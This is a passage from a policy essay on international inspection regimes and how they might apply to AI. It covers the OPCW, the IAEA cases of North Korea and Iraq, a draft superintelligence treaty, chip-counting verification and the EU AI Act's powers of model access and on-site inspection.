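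A week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three suspected chemical weapons sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets. Under the convention's rules, inspectors could have got inside within that week.

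The war in Ukraine has led to many more accusations. The Kyiv Independent's *OPCW both Russian and Ukrainian chemical weapons claims insufficiently substantiated* reports that Russia and Ukraine accused each other of using chemical weapons in 2024, but neither had officially asked the OPCW to investigate. Ukraine later asked for an independent investigation, which might need the support of a majority of members, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use*. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield and called on the OPCW to identify those responsible.

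Governments prefer a route that needs votes over a challenge inspection, which needs none. This is partly because most evidence of battlefield use is on the battlefield, where Ukraine can invite investigators itself. A challenge inspection would be more useful at a Russian depot or laboratory, but Russia would have days to prepare, and a visit that found nothing would help Russia. The accuser also has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source, and it risks a demand for an inspection of its own facilities in return.

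These deterrents have little to do with the voting rule. The threshold for blocking an inspection is very high, so the rule does not explain the lack of requests. Under the convention, an accusation can easily lead to an inspection, but a government must first make the accusation.

The OPCW might also struggle to respond to a request for a challenge inspection. OPCW (2025) records that member states have asked its staff since 2003 to maintain a high standard of readiness for one. But TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that members had failed to pay about 20 million euros, a quarter of the year's budget, and that the director-general had asked all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December. It is unclear whether she would make an exception for a challenge inspection. A state can ask her in advance whether staff can act immediately.

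### An automatic trigger for AI

If governments are reluctant to accuse each other, challenge inspections could be triggered without an accusation. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (Uppsala University, June 2026), proposes that unusual patterns of computing activity should trigger them automatically. The paper came out of a two-day workshop and draws on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties.

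One proposal would create a new organisation for a multilateral AI treaty. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports, patterns in cloud use, and data that operators supply voluntarily. Anomalies would trigger on-site inspections automatically, because states tend not to demand inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. Member states could also request inspections, and the largest facilities would receive routine visits.

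The proposal sets no threshold for an anomaly and leaves calibrating the triggers to later work. This is a large omission because whoever sets the threshold largely decides who gets inspected. If states write it into the treaty, it may soon be out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas under the test-ban treaty a single negative vote defeats an ordinary amendment. If the organisation's staff set the threshold, they can keep it current, but governments would be giving international officials the power to send inspectors into their most valuable data centres. The test-ban treaty has a compromise for technical changes, which take effect if no state objects within 90 days. If one does, the members decide together. An AI treaty could use that procedure for thresholds, although the states with the most data centres would probably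 object often.

False alarms would be a constant problem. As an illustration, suppose that the organisation monitors 1,000 data centres and takes one reading a week from each:

- If 1% of the readings from lawful sites set off an alarm, there would be about 520 false alarms a year.
- If the rate were 0.1%, there would be about 52. Even if one site broke the rules each year and the system always caught it, 98% of alarms would be false.

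An inspectorate could cope with 52 visits, since the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, by Andersson Sundén and colleagues' count. The greater burden would fall on the inspected companies, which would have to admit foreign inspectors because a heatwave had raised their cooling bills or they had gained a large new customer. Under the existing treaties, a state that makes an abusive accusation can be made to pay or have its rights suspended. Neither penalty can be applied to an algorithm, so the treaty would have to say who compensates the company.

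Using voluntary data also gives operators a reason to share less, because the system is more likely to flag something odd in detailed records. An operator planning a violation can share nothing, or spread its training over several sites to keep each one below the threshold.

The test-ban treaty, the closest precedent, suggests that states would not accept such a trigger. Its network of 337 facilities monitors seismic waves and radioactive particles, which are easier to interpret than a data centre's electricity use, yet an inspection can begin only if a state requests it and 30 Council members approve. States might be more willing to accept a weaker version, in which an anomaly would automatically oblige the host state to provide an explanation within 72 hours. An inspection would follow only if the explanation failed to satisfy the organisation's staff and the members did not block the inspection.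 Governments would still not have to make the accusation themselves, and the explanation would resolve most innocent cases without a visit.

Even if an inspection were triggered automatically, the host state could still refuse it, as North Korea did when an international agency accused it on the basis of laboratory evidence.

### North Korea, 1993

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement entered into force only in April 1992. The next month it declared its nuclear material, including plutonium it claimed to have extracted in a single campaign in 1990 at its Nyongbyon complex. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), these matched neither each other nor the declared history of the fuel. North Korea might therefore have made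 more plutonium than it had declared, but the agency could not say whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

In September 1992 the agency's officials briefly visited two sites they suspected of holding nuclear waste. One turned out to be unrelated to nuclear work. The other looked like a one-storey building under military control, but the agency later learned that the building had an underground level. The agency asked to return and take samples, and to visit a second suspected waste site.

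North Korea objected that the sites were military, not nuclear, and that the agency had relied on information from a third party. The agency replied that military status does not exempt a site if there is reason to think it is relevant to the safeguards agreement. It added that it could not ignore the outside information, because its own samples had already cast doubt on North Korea's declaration. A government could make both objections to an inspection of an AI data centre, particularly if a rival's intelligence service had told the verifier about it.

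The agency's director general, Hans Blix, formally requested access on 9 February 1993. He used the agreement's provision for special inspections, which allows the agency to seek more information or visit more places if the information it has is inadequate. The Additional Protocol, which provides for complementary access, did not yet exist. The agency had just failed to detect Iraq's secret programme, and Time's *Bomb Brigades* reported that the agency hoped to avoid a similar embarrassment.

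A special inspection does not depend on an accusation by another state, but the IAEA must obtain the additional access "in agreement with" the state being inspected. A disagreement normally goes to dispute settlement. However, if the agency's Board decides that an action is "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to take that action without delay. The Board did so on 25 February, sixteen days after the request.

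North Korea replied by citing an American and South Korean military exercise and a "state of semi war". On 12 March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency pointed out that withdrawal takes three months and that the safeguards agreement remained binding until then. On 16 March North Korea said it could not receive the inspectors. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council.

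In May 1993 the UN Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. China, North Korea's main ally, abstained. In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it then admitted inspectors only for limited tasks, such as maintaining equipment at declared facilities. According to the IAEA, there was no inspection activity between September and December. In May 1994 the reactor's operators hastily removed its fuel in a way that made it impossible to check the reactor's history. When the IAEA's Board cut off most technical assistance, North Korea left the agency.

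A deal with the United States ended the crisis in October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two modern reactors, and the IAEA would monitor the freeze. North Korea did not have to satisfy the agency fully until key reactor components were about to arrive, so refusing the inspection gave it bargaining power for years. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. The IAEA concluded in 2003 that it had never been able to verify the original declaration. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

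The law had worked fairly well up to a point. The agency detected a discrepancy, and the Board overrode the objections and found North Korea non-compliant within eight weeks of the request. But neither body could make the country open the building.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

The inspections in Iraq were compulsory from the beginning. In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council adopted Resolution 687. It required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would inspect the weapons and missiles, and the IAEA would handle the nuclear programme. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind states without their consent. An oil embargo would remain until Iraq complied.

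Iraq accepted the resolution, then obstructed the inspections. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. The Council responded in August with Resolution 707, which demanded unrestricted access to any site. In September inspectors found documents about the nuclear weapons programme in Baghdad, and Iraqi forces held them in a car park for four days to get the papers back. In July 1992 another team waited outside the agriculture ministry for more than two weeks without getting in.

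Even so, the inspectors found and destroyed a great deal. In 1995 Iraq finally admitted that it had made biological weapons, after UNSCOM confronted it with records of its imports and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. UNSCOM could keep coming back for years, which made a false account hard to sustain.

The Council's support for the inspections weakened. Russia, France and China increasingly wanted to lift the sanctions, while the United States suggested that sanctions might stay as long as Saddam did, which gave Iraq less reason to cooperate. By 1997 the main dispute was about Saddam's presidential sites. A compromise in February 1998 let inspectors into eight of these sites if diplomats accompanied them. In October Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM, and in December the inspectors left shortly before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. Press reports in January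 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used UNSCOM for eavesdropping, which strengthened Iraq's long-standing accusation that the inspectors were spying.

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, with Russia, France and China abstaining. Iraq refused to admit its inspectors for almost three years and agreed only in September 2002, when the United States was threatening war. Resolution 1441, which the Council adopted unanimously that November, gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to comply. The resolution granted inspectors immediate and unconditional access to every site, including the presidential ones, and the right to interview Iraqis in private.

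UNMOVIC, led by Blix, carried out more than 700 inspections in less than four months. He reported that Iraq generally gave prompt access but had not accounted for all its old weapons. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 without a further resolution, over the objections of France, Russia and China. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no significant stocks left.

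Iraq therefore shows the danger of presuming that a refusal conceals a violation. That presumption would have been roughly right about North Korea, but it was wrong about Iraq by 2002. Iraq had obstructed inspectors and committed earlier violations, but it no longer had the weapons. If an AI treaty attached severe consequences to that presumption, it should give the accused state a way to rebut it, such as a late inspection on strict terms.

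### The veto and the states that host AI developers

The Security Council has the strongest power in international law to order inspections. An order needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on binding measures under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto an order to inspect its own territory.

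The veto protects the leading American and Chinese AI developers, as well as Google DeepMind in London and Mistral in Paris, because the Security Council could not impose anything like Resolution 687 on them at home unless their own government allowed it. The veto may also protect them abroad. If an American company trained a dangerous model at a data centre in the Gulf, the host state would have no veto, but the United States could use its own.

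A permanent member of the Security Council can also stop an investigation already under way. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW's members responded the next year by voting to give the organisation its own team, which later blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks. No state has a veto in the OPCW, and permanent members of the Security Council are not guaranteed a seat on its Executive Council. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat, receiving 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

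An AI treaty could likewise leave decisions about inspections to its own members. It could also let them penalise a refusal directly. The test-ban treaty, for example, would allow its members to suspend a state's rights under the treaty. Such a penalty might be enough to persuade a smaller host state to admit inspectors, particularly one that depends on imported chips, but it would put much less pressure on the United States or China. If either of them refused an inspection, the most likely penalty would be that the other stopped admitting inspectors too.

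## Inspection clauses proposed for AI agreements

An inspection protocol for AI would need to supplement an existing duty. That duty might come from a European human rights treaty, the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, or the dialogue the United States and China announced in September 2026.

### Looking for a duty to verify

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), and it had 21 signatories in June 2026, according to a Council of Europe notice. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including three Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia entry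 *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records the EU's ratification but no date on which the treaty binds it, so the convention is apparently not yet in force.

The convention applies to public authorities and to companies that use AI on their behalf, as the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua explains. For other companies, each state chooses between applying the convention's obligations and taking its own measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the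 rule of law. The convention would therefore usually not cover a developer training an unreleased model in its own data centre.

Even within its scope, the convention gives an inspector little to measure. The Greek news site Newsbeast reports that states must take measures appropriate to the severity and likelihood of the risks. An inspector could check whether a state has passed a law, but the treaty contains no figure for judging whether a particular data centre complies. States report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that.

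Article 26 is the most promising basis for an inspection clause. It requires each state to have an independent oversight body with the "necessary powers", and a protocol could specify that these powers include entering a developer's premises. However, the inspectors would be national, and China has not signed.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

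Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but its promise to stop is much harder to verify because the company writes its own thresholds and can rewrite them. The commitments are also voluntary and place no obligations on states, so a protocol between states would have nothing to supplement. A legislature could make a company's framework binding and add a right of entry, but it would then be creating a new duty as well as a power to inspect.

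The American and Chinese governments could make binding commitments on AI, but so far they have mainly agreed to talk. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). The next exchange was due by November. Inspectors would not need to enter a data centre to verify that these meetings took place.

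None of the three, then, contains a duty precise enough for inspections of AI facilities. The talks could still produce one.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the duty and the inspections together in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and they propose halting progress towards it, potentially for decades. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for this, so they also sketch a series of smaller steps. In one early stage, the United States and China would notify each other of large training runs and every year exchange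 confidential lists of data-centre locations and capacities, which would be precise enough for inspectors to check.

The full draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft instead limits the number of arithmetic steps used in training, called floating-point operations (FLOP). It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly below what some leading models had already used in 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval. A developer that exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to have been trying to build superintelligence, so the verifier does not have to prove intent.

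States would have to declare every facility that holds a "covered chip cluster", a connected set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the requirement would apply to many university laboratories and small companies. According to the proposal's calculation, an undeclared cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the banned level of training.

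| Duty in the draft | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Find all covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them | 120 days after the agreement takes effect |
| Update the register | Every 90 days |
| Give notice before moving chips | 14 days, and the move also needs approval |
| Admit a challenge inspection | 24 hours after the Executive Council calls for it |
| Answer another state's concern | 36 hours to acknowledge it, 5 days to explain |
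| Give notice of withdrawal | 12 months |

The first deadline, in Article V, gives states 120 days to find all clusters of 16 to 100 chips, but the plan in an appendix has that search continuing for up to two years. A state that followed the appendix in good faith could therefore be in breach. Setting separate deadlines for different cluster sizes, an option the paper discusses, would solve this.

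The draft creates a Coalition Technical Body to coordinate verification, under an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. Declared clusters would be monitored continuously through some mix of resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work. Any training run that needs approval would also need written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Either could refuse, and the draft does not specify acceptable grounds for refusal, so a Chinese inspector could stop a modest American project for commercial reasons.

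Military and intelligence data centres would not be exempt, but foreign inspectors might have less physical access to them. This arrangement is stricter than the American exclusion from the Additional Protocol.

If the technical body cannot verify what a cluster is doing, the operator must switch the chips off. This is a good way to deal with obstruction at a declared site, because nobody has to prove a violation and the operator loses money for as long as the obstruction lasts. However, each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States and China could both protect their own clusters.

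### When the accused has a veto

Article X covers undeclared sites. Any party may request a challenge inspection based on "credible information" about dangerous AI activities, and the host state must grant access within 24 hours of the Council's call. While waiting for access, officials may inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. The chemical weapons treaty's exit checks cover vehicles but not people, and neither agreement's checks cover network traffic.

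The larger weakness is that an inspection needs consensus on the Council, and an accused member keeps its vote. China and the United States could each veto visits to their own sites, while smaller states would have no such protection. Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its voting rule. The requesting and inspected states must also both approve the inspection team, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

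The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has another version of the treaty, in which Article III requires only a majority vote for a challenge inspection. That is an improvement if the Council is large, but on a council of two, both members would still have to agree.

Without the veto, the two governments might never join, and the draft lets each continue to gather its own intelligence. It also forbids states from interfering with one another's satellites and other remote surveillance, as American and Soviet arms control treaties did. But if a satellite image raised a suspicion and led a government to ask for a visit, the accused government could refuse.

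No clause deals specifically with refusal of an inspection. The Council may order more monitoring, demand that a state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", but these steps require consensus too. A Council member could therefore block them, leaving other states to act on their own. Article XII allows those states to use sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes if they have credible evidence of a forbidden project. The draft does not specify whether turning inspectors away counts as such evidence, which is a serious omission after the invasion of Iraq. The article also claims to authorise strikes on states outside the agreement, although a treaty cannot remove a non-member's protection under the UN Charter. The justification offered is self-defence, but many governments and lawyers reject a right to strike before an attack is imminent.

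The draft is also vague about implementing legislation. States must "ensure" that clusters are in declared facilities and "prevent" forbidden training, but only the article on verifying research explicitly requires them to enact or amend statutes, and only so that they can impose penalties. A state could join without giving inspectors any right to enter a private data centre. The authors cite the 1998 US law implementing the chemical weapons treaty. A clause requiring every party to pass a comparable law would fill the gap.

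### Inspecting research

A limit on computation becomes less useful as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips. Work on narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains legal.

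Article IX, on verification, requires each state to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. It would allow American and Chinese officials to interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. The book's version of Article IX has an international agency conduct the interviews and place the auditors, and adds monitoring of researchers' "whereabouts".

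The authors think this is manageable because few people are relevant. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. But they concede that a few researchers working on a different approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

As drafted, Article IX lists methods that verification "could include" and obliges states to assist, but it does not create an inspection power because it does not require researchers to answer questions or laboratories to admit auditors. A researcher's home state may also supervise an interview to prevent misconduct. This protects people from foreign pressure, but few employees would describe a secret government project with a government official present.

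Interviews also raise a problem of scope. An auditor looking for forbidden ideas has to understand the laboratory's unpublished work, whereas an inspector can count chips without knowing what they are for. The auditor's government would therefore learn its rival's most valuable knowledge.

### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

Inspectors could start with very simple hardware checks. Scher and Thiergart suggest visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites. Because training could be spread out in this way, they think verifiers may also need to monitor fairly small data centres.

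Another proposed inspection does not require access to code. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections within the group but a very slow connection to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, which requires sending little data, but could not exchange enough data with other groups to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables and return to see that nobody had changed them. A right of entry alone would not be enough, because the operator would also have to accept limits on how it builds its network.

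Baker and colleagues set a much higher threshold than the MIRI draft. They consider only the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months, which would exempt small laboratories. For declared clusters, they would use security features in the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure power use. All of these could give the verifier false information if someone had tampered with the hardware. One remedy is for the verifier to scan a chip's physical layout and compare it with the engineers' description of the design. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved research problems.

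Checking a chip's design also requires different legal powers from visiting a data centre. The design files belong to the chip's designer, often a company in another country, and the verifier may need to take a chip away to scan it. A clause that lets inspectors enter "the facility" does not cover obtaining those files or removing a chip.

Baker and colleagues' most readily available methods for finding undeclared clusters are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. All three can begin before the new hardware exists, but their success depends on whether people talk. Smuggling makes these clusters harder to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and the buyers are unlikely to register them.

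Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses and looks for an AI equivalent of each. She discusses three in detail:

- A public database of news, patents, research papers and shipping records is highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission.
- Voluntary reports by developers are moderately feasible, because companies already publish some of this information but can stop.
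- Confidential inventories of the hardware in each data centre have low feasibility, because they need a central body with the power to compel companies, and none exists.

The last rating is fair for a worldwide scheme but too pessimistic for an agreement between two states. A national statute could compel the inventories, and the two governments could then exchange them and visit each other's sites. Bilateral arms control has usually worked this way. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* reports that 58 of the 61 verification mechanisms in bilateral agreements rely on the parties to inspect each other. In multilateral agreements the share is 53%, and the rest rely on international bodies.

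A drawback of doing without a central body is that remote monitoring is less likely. International bodies use it eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other, according to Uppsala University (2026). Continuous monitoring suits data centres because their activity can change within minutes. The United States and China might therefore begin with mutual visits and later put a joint technical staff in charge of cameras and sensors.

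### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with the authority to inspect the most powerful systems. The next month Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the think tank Chatham House replied in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. They argued that nuclear safeguards depend on physical materials that inspectors can measure and trace, whereas AI is largely intangible. Krawec, who takes no side, cites Horowitz (2024) as another rejection of the nuclear model and notes that critics also point to problems of enforcement and the role of states.

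Supporters reply that AI has a physical ingredient too. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors they contain. Krawec adds that the critics usually reject the whole institution, although some of its tools could work without it. The MIRI draft copies the nuclear bargain for enforcement. States that accept inspections can buy AI chips, while sales to everyone else are forbidden by default.

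These replies work for now, but they overlook that the computation needed for a given AI capability may fall over time. The IAEA, by contrast, has for decades used eight kilograms as the amount of plutonium that might make a bomb. If the computation needed falls to a third every year, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. Within four years, the number of chips needed for that model would be close to the level where they expect this difficulty.

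MIRI's proposed agreement would restrict research. This approach is coherent but very demanding, because it replaces the relatively modest task of counting chips with supervising scientists. Governments unwilling to do that could still use nuclear-style inspections to slow a race or build trust for several years, though the system probably would not last as long as nuclear safeguards have. Inspections do the most good before training ends, because anyone who obtains a copy of a trained model's weights can run it elsewhere.

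### A protocol in outline

Suppose that the American and Chinese talks produced a short agreement under which each state declares every site with computing capacity above 10,000 H100s, including its location, its operator and the number of chips. Intelligence agencies can probably find sites of that size, so leaving one out would be risky. The two states could then add visits through a protocol like this one:

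| Article | Provision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Status | The agreement continues to apply; where the two texts conflict, the protocol prevails | The Additional Protocol uses the same rule |
| 2. Places | Inspectors may enter every building on a declared site, and any other site drawing over 5 megawatts if the host state cannot explain the power use | 10,000 H100s draw 7 megawatts before cooling, and newer chips need less for the same work |
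| 3. Inspectors | Each state proposes a list once a year; the other may strike out names then, but not after a request | An objection cannot delay a visit |
| 4. Trigger | Each declared site receives an initial visit; after that, each state may choose 12 declared sites a year without giving reasons | Neither state has to accuse the other or win a vote |
| 5. Notice | 24 hours, during which the operator must preserve its logs and may not move chips | Evidence at a data centre is easy to delete |
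| 6. Activities | Inspectors count chips, read serial numbers, check purchase and power records, and fit seals and cameras; they may not see weights, code or customers' data | The declaration concerns hardware only |
| 7. Domestic law | Before the protocol takes effect, each state passes a law that obliges operators to admit inspectors, penalises refusal and lets officials open a site against the operator's wishes | A treaty does not normally bind the operator |
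| 8. Refusal | If inspectors are still outside after 48 hours, the host state is in breach, whatever the site contains; the other may suspend visits and chip exports until a late inspection takes place | The penalty requires no guess about what the site was hiding |
| 9. Revision | The two states review the 10,000-chip threshold every year | Training methods improve |

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose an operator declares 20,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them, or 5%, to another building. If inspectors check 60 randomly chosen positions where chips should be, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95^60). If only 200 chips were missing, they would need to check about 300 positions for the same chance.

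By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 stolen H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days. Annual visits alone would therefore be too slow to catch the theft in time, but seals and cameras would show a removal soon after it happened.

Inspectors could not use the protocol to learn what the declared chips had computed, but they would not need to, because the agreement it supplements does not limit training. They would also miss an operator that kept 9,000 chips at each of five sites, because none of those sites would have to be declared. Adding inspectors would not help. The two states would have to amend the original duty to declare chips so that it counted all the chips an operator controlled, across all its sites.

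## European Union powers to enter premises and examine models

The European Union already has binding duties for AI developers and officials who can enforce them, both of which the proposed AI agreements between states still lack. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI models and AI systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built on it, such as a chatbot. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and some of the systems built on them. It can demand deep technical access to a model. It can also send officials into a company's premises to check a system, but its power to enter premises to check a model is doubtful.

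### Examining a model

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure. To check compliance, the Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs under Article 91.

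Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the information from the company is not enough. The office must first consult a board of member-state representatives. The Commission can then request access to the model through a programming interface (API) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

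The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how deep this access can go. It may include:

- the source code and the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and possibly more

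The Commission must specify in a decision which of these it wants, by what technical means and by when. It can also set a minimum connection speed, so a provider cannot comply with a connection too slow for thousands of tests. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the provider may not impose constraints that "materially impede" it. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in could not query the main model, but a provider that imposed that limit on a Commission evaluation would risk a fine.

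The Commission may also require a provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise the company could see which tests they ran and prepare the model for the next round. But companies also use such logs to detect stolen passwords or copying of the weights. The regulation allows this requirement only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, so the Commission could compromise, for example by keeping the logs itself and giving them to the company afterwards.

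In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. If it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage, for example to health, it can temporarily keep a model off the market.

### Entering premises to check an AI system

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added Article 75a to the AI Act. The article gives the AI Office a full inspection power, but only over the AI systems listed in Article 75(1). Most are systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. The list also covers AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

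The AI Office does not supervise systems built on the same group's model if they are for use in critical infrastructure or the courts, or if they come from police forces, border authorities or financial institutions. It also has no authority over those related to certain regulated products, such as medical devices. If a start-up builds a chatbot on another company's model, a national authority normally supervises the chatbot, while the AI Office supervises the model.

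During an inspection, AI Office officials may:

- enter the operator's business premises, land or property in the Union
- examine books, data and other relevant material, on whatever medium the company stores them
- take copies
- question staff and record their answers
- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires

The AI Office can inspect a company without warning it or first opening a formal investigation, but it must tell the national authority beforehand. At the inspection, it must inform the company of the inspection's subject and purpose, the possible fines and the right to go to court. To protect evidence, it can order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. Articles 91 and 92 do not provide for a similar order covering models.

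If someone obstructs the officials, the national authority has to help them and, where appropriate, ask the police to do so.

Article 75a lets officials enter the premises "of the operator concerned", so a developer that rents servers in a cloud company's data centre could argue that the building belongs to somebody else. The EU's general law on product inspections, Regulation 2019/1020, is broader and covers any premises that a business uses for its trade. However, the European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that the AI Office may not use the general powers to get around the limits of the specific ones. The AI Office could reply that a rented hall is the tenant's business premises, as a rented office would be. That argument is fairly good if the developer has its own locked hall, but much weaker if it rents computing time on machines that it shares with other customers.

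### An addition to existing duties

Article 75a is a supplementary power, since some of the duties it helps enforce predate it. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act's bans on practices such as manipulative techniques and social scoring have applied since February 2025. The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI system has applied since August 2026.

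Before the amendment, Article 75(1) of the Act already gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Those powers come from Regulation 2019/1020 and include unannounced inspections and entry to business premises. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* marks every paragraph of the new article as absent from the earlier text, but the legislators describe the article as specifying, complementing and constraining these general powers.

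The amendment's clearest additions are the powers to seal premises, order companies to retain data and impose daily penalties, and a procedure for involving national courts. It also extended coverage to systems from other companies in the model developer's group. Without the amendment, the AI Office could have relied on the general powers, but its first inspection of an AI company would probably have led to a dispute over how a law written for toys and machinery applies to software.

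These powers will affect larger developers more once the Act's most detailed requirements, those for high-risk systems, apply. The Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, officials who enter an office under Article 75a can check little beyond compliance with the bans and the transparency rules.

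The Act gives the AI Office its strongest power to enter premises for enforcing relatively light duties. The duties that matter most for catastrophic risks, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities and protecting its weights from theft, fall under the provisions on models, which do not mention entry.

### Does access to infrastructure include the building?

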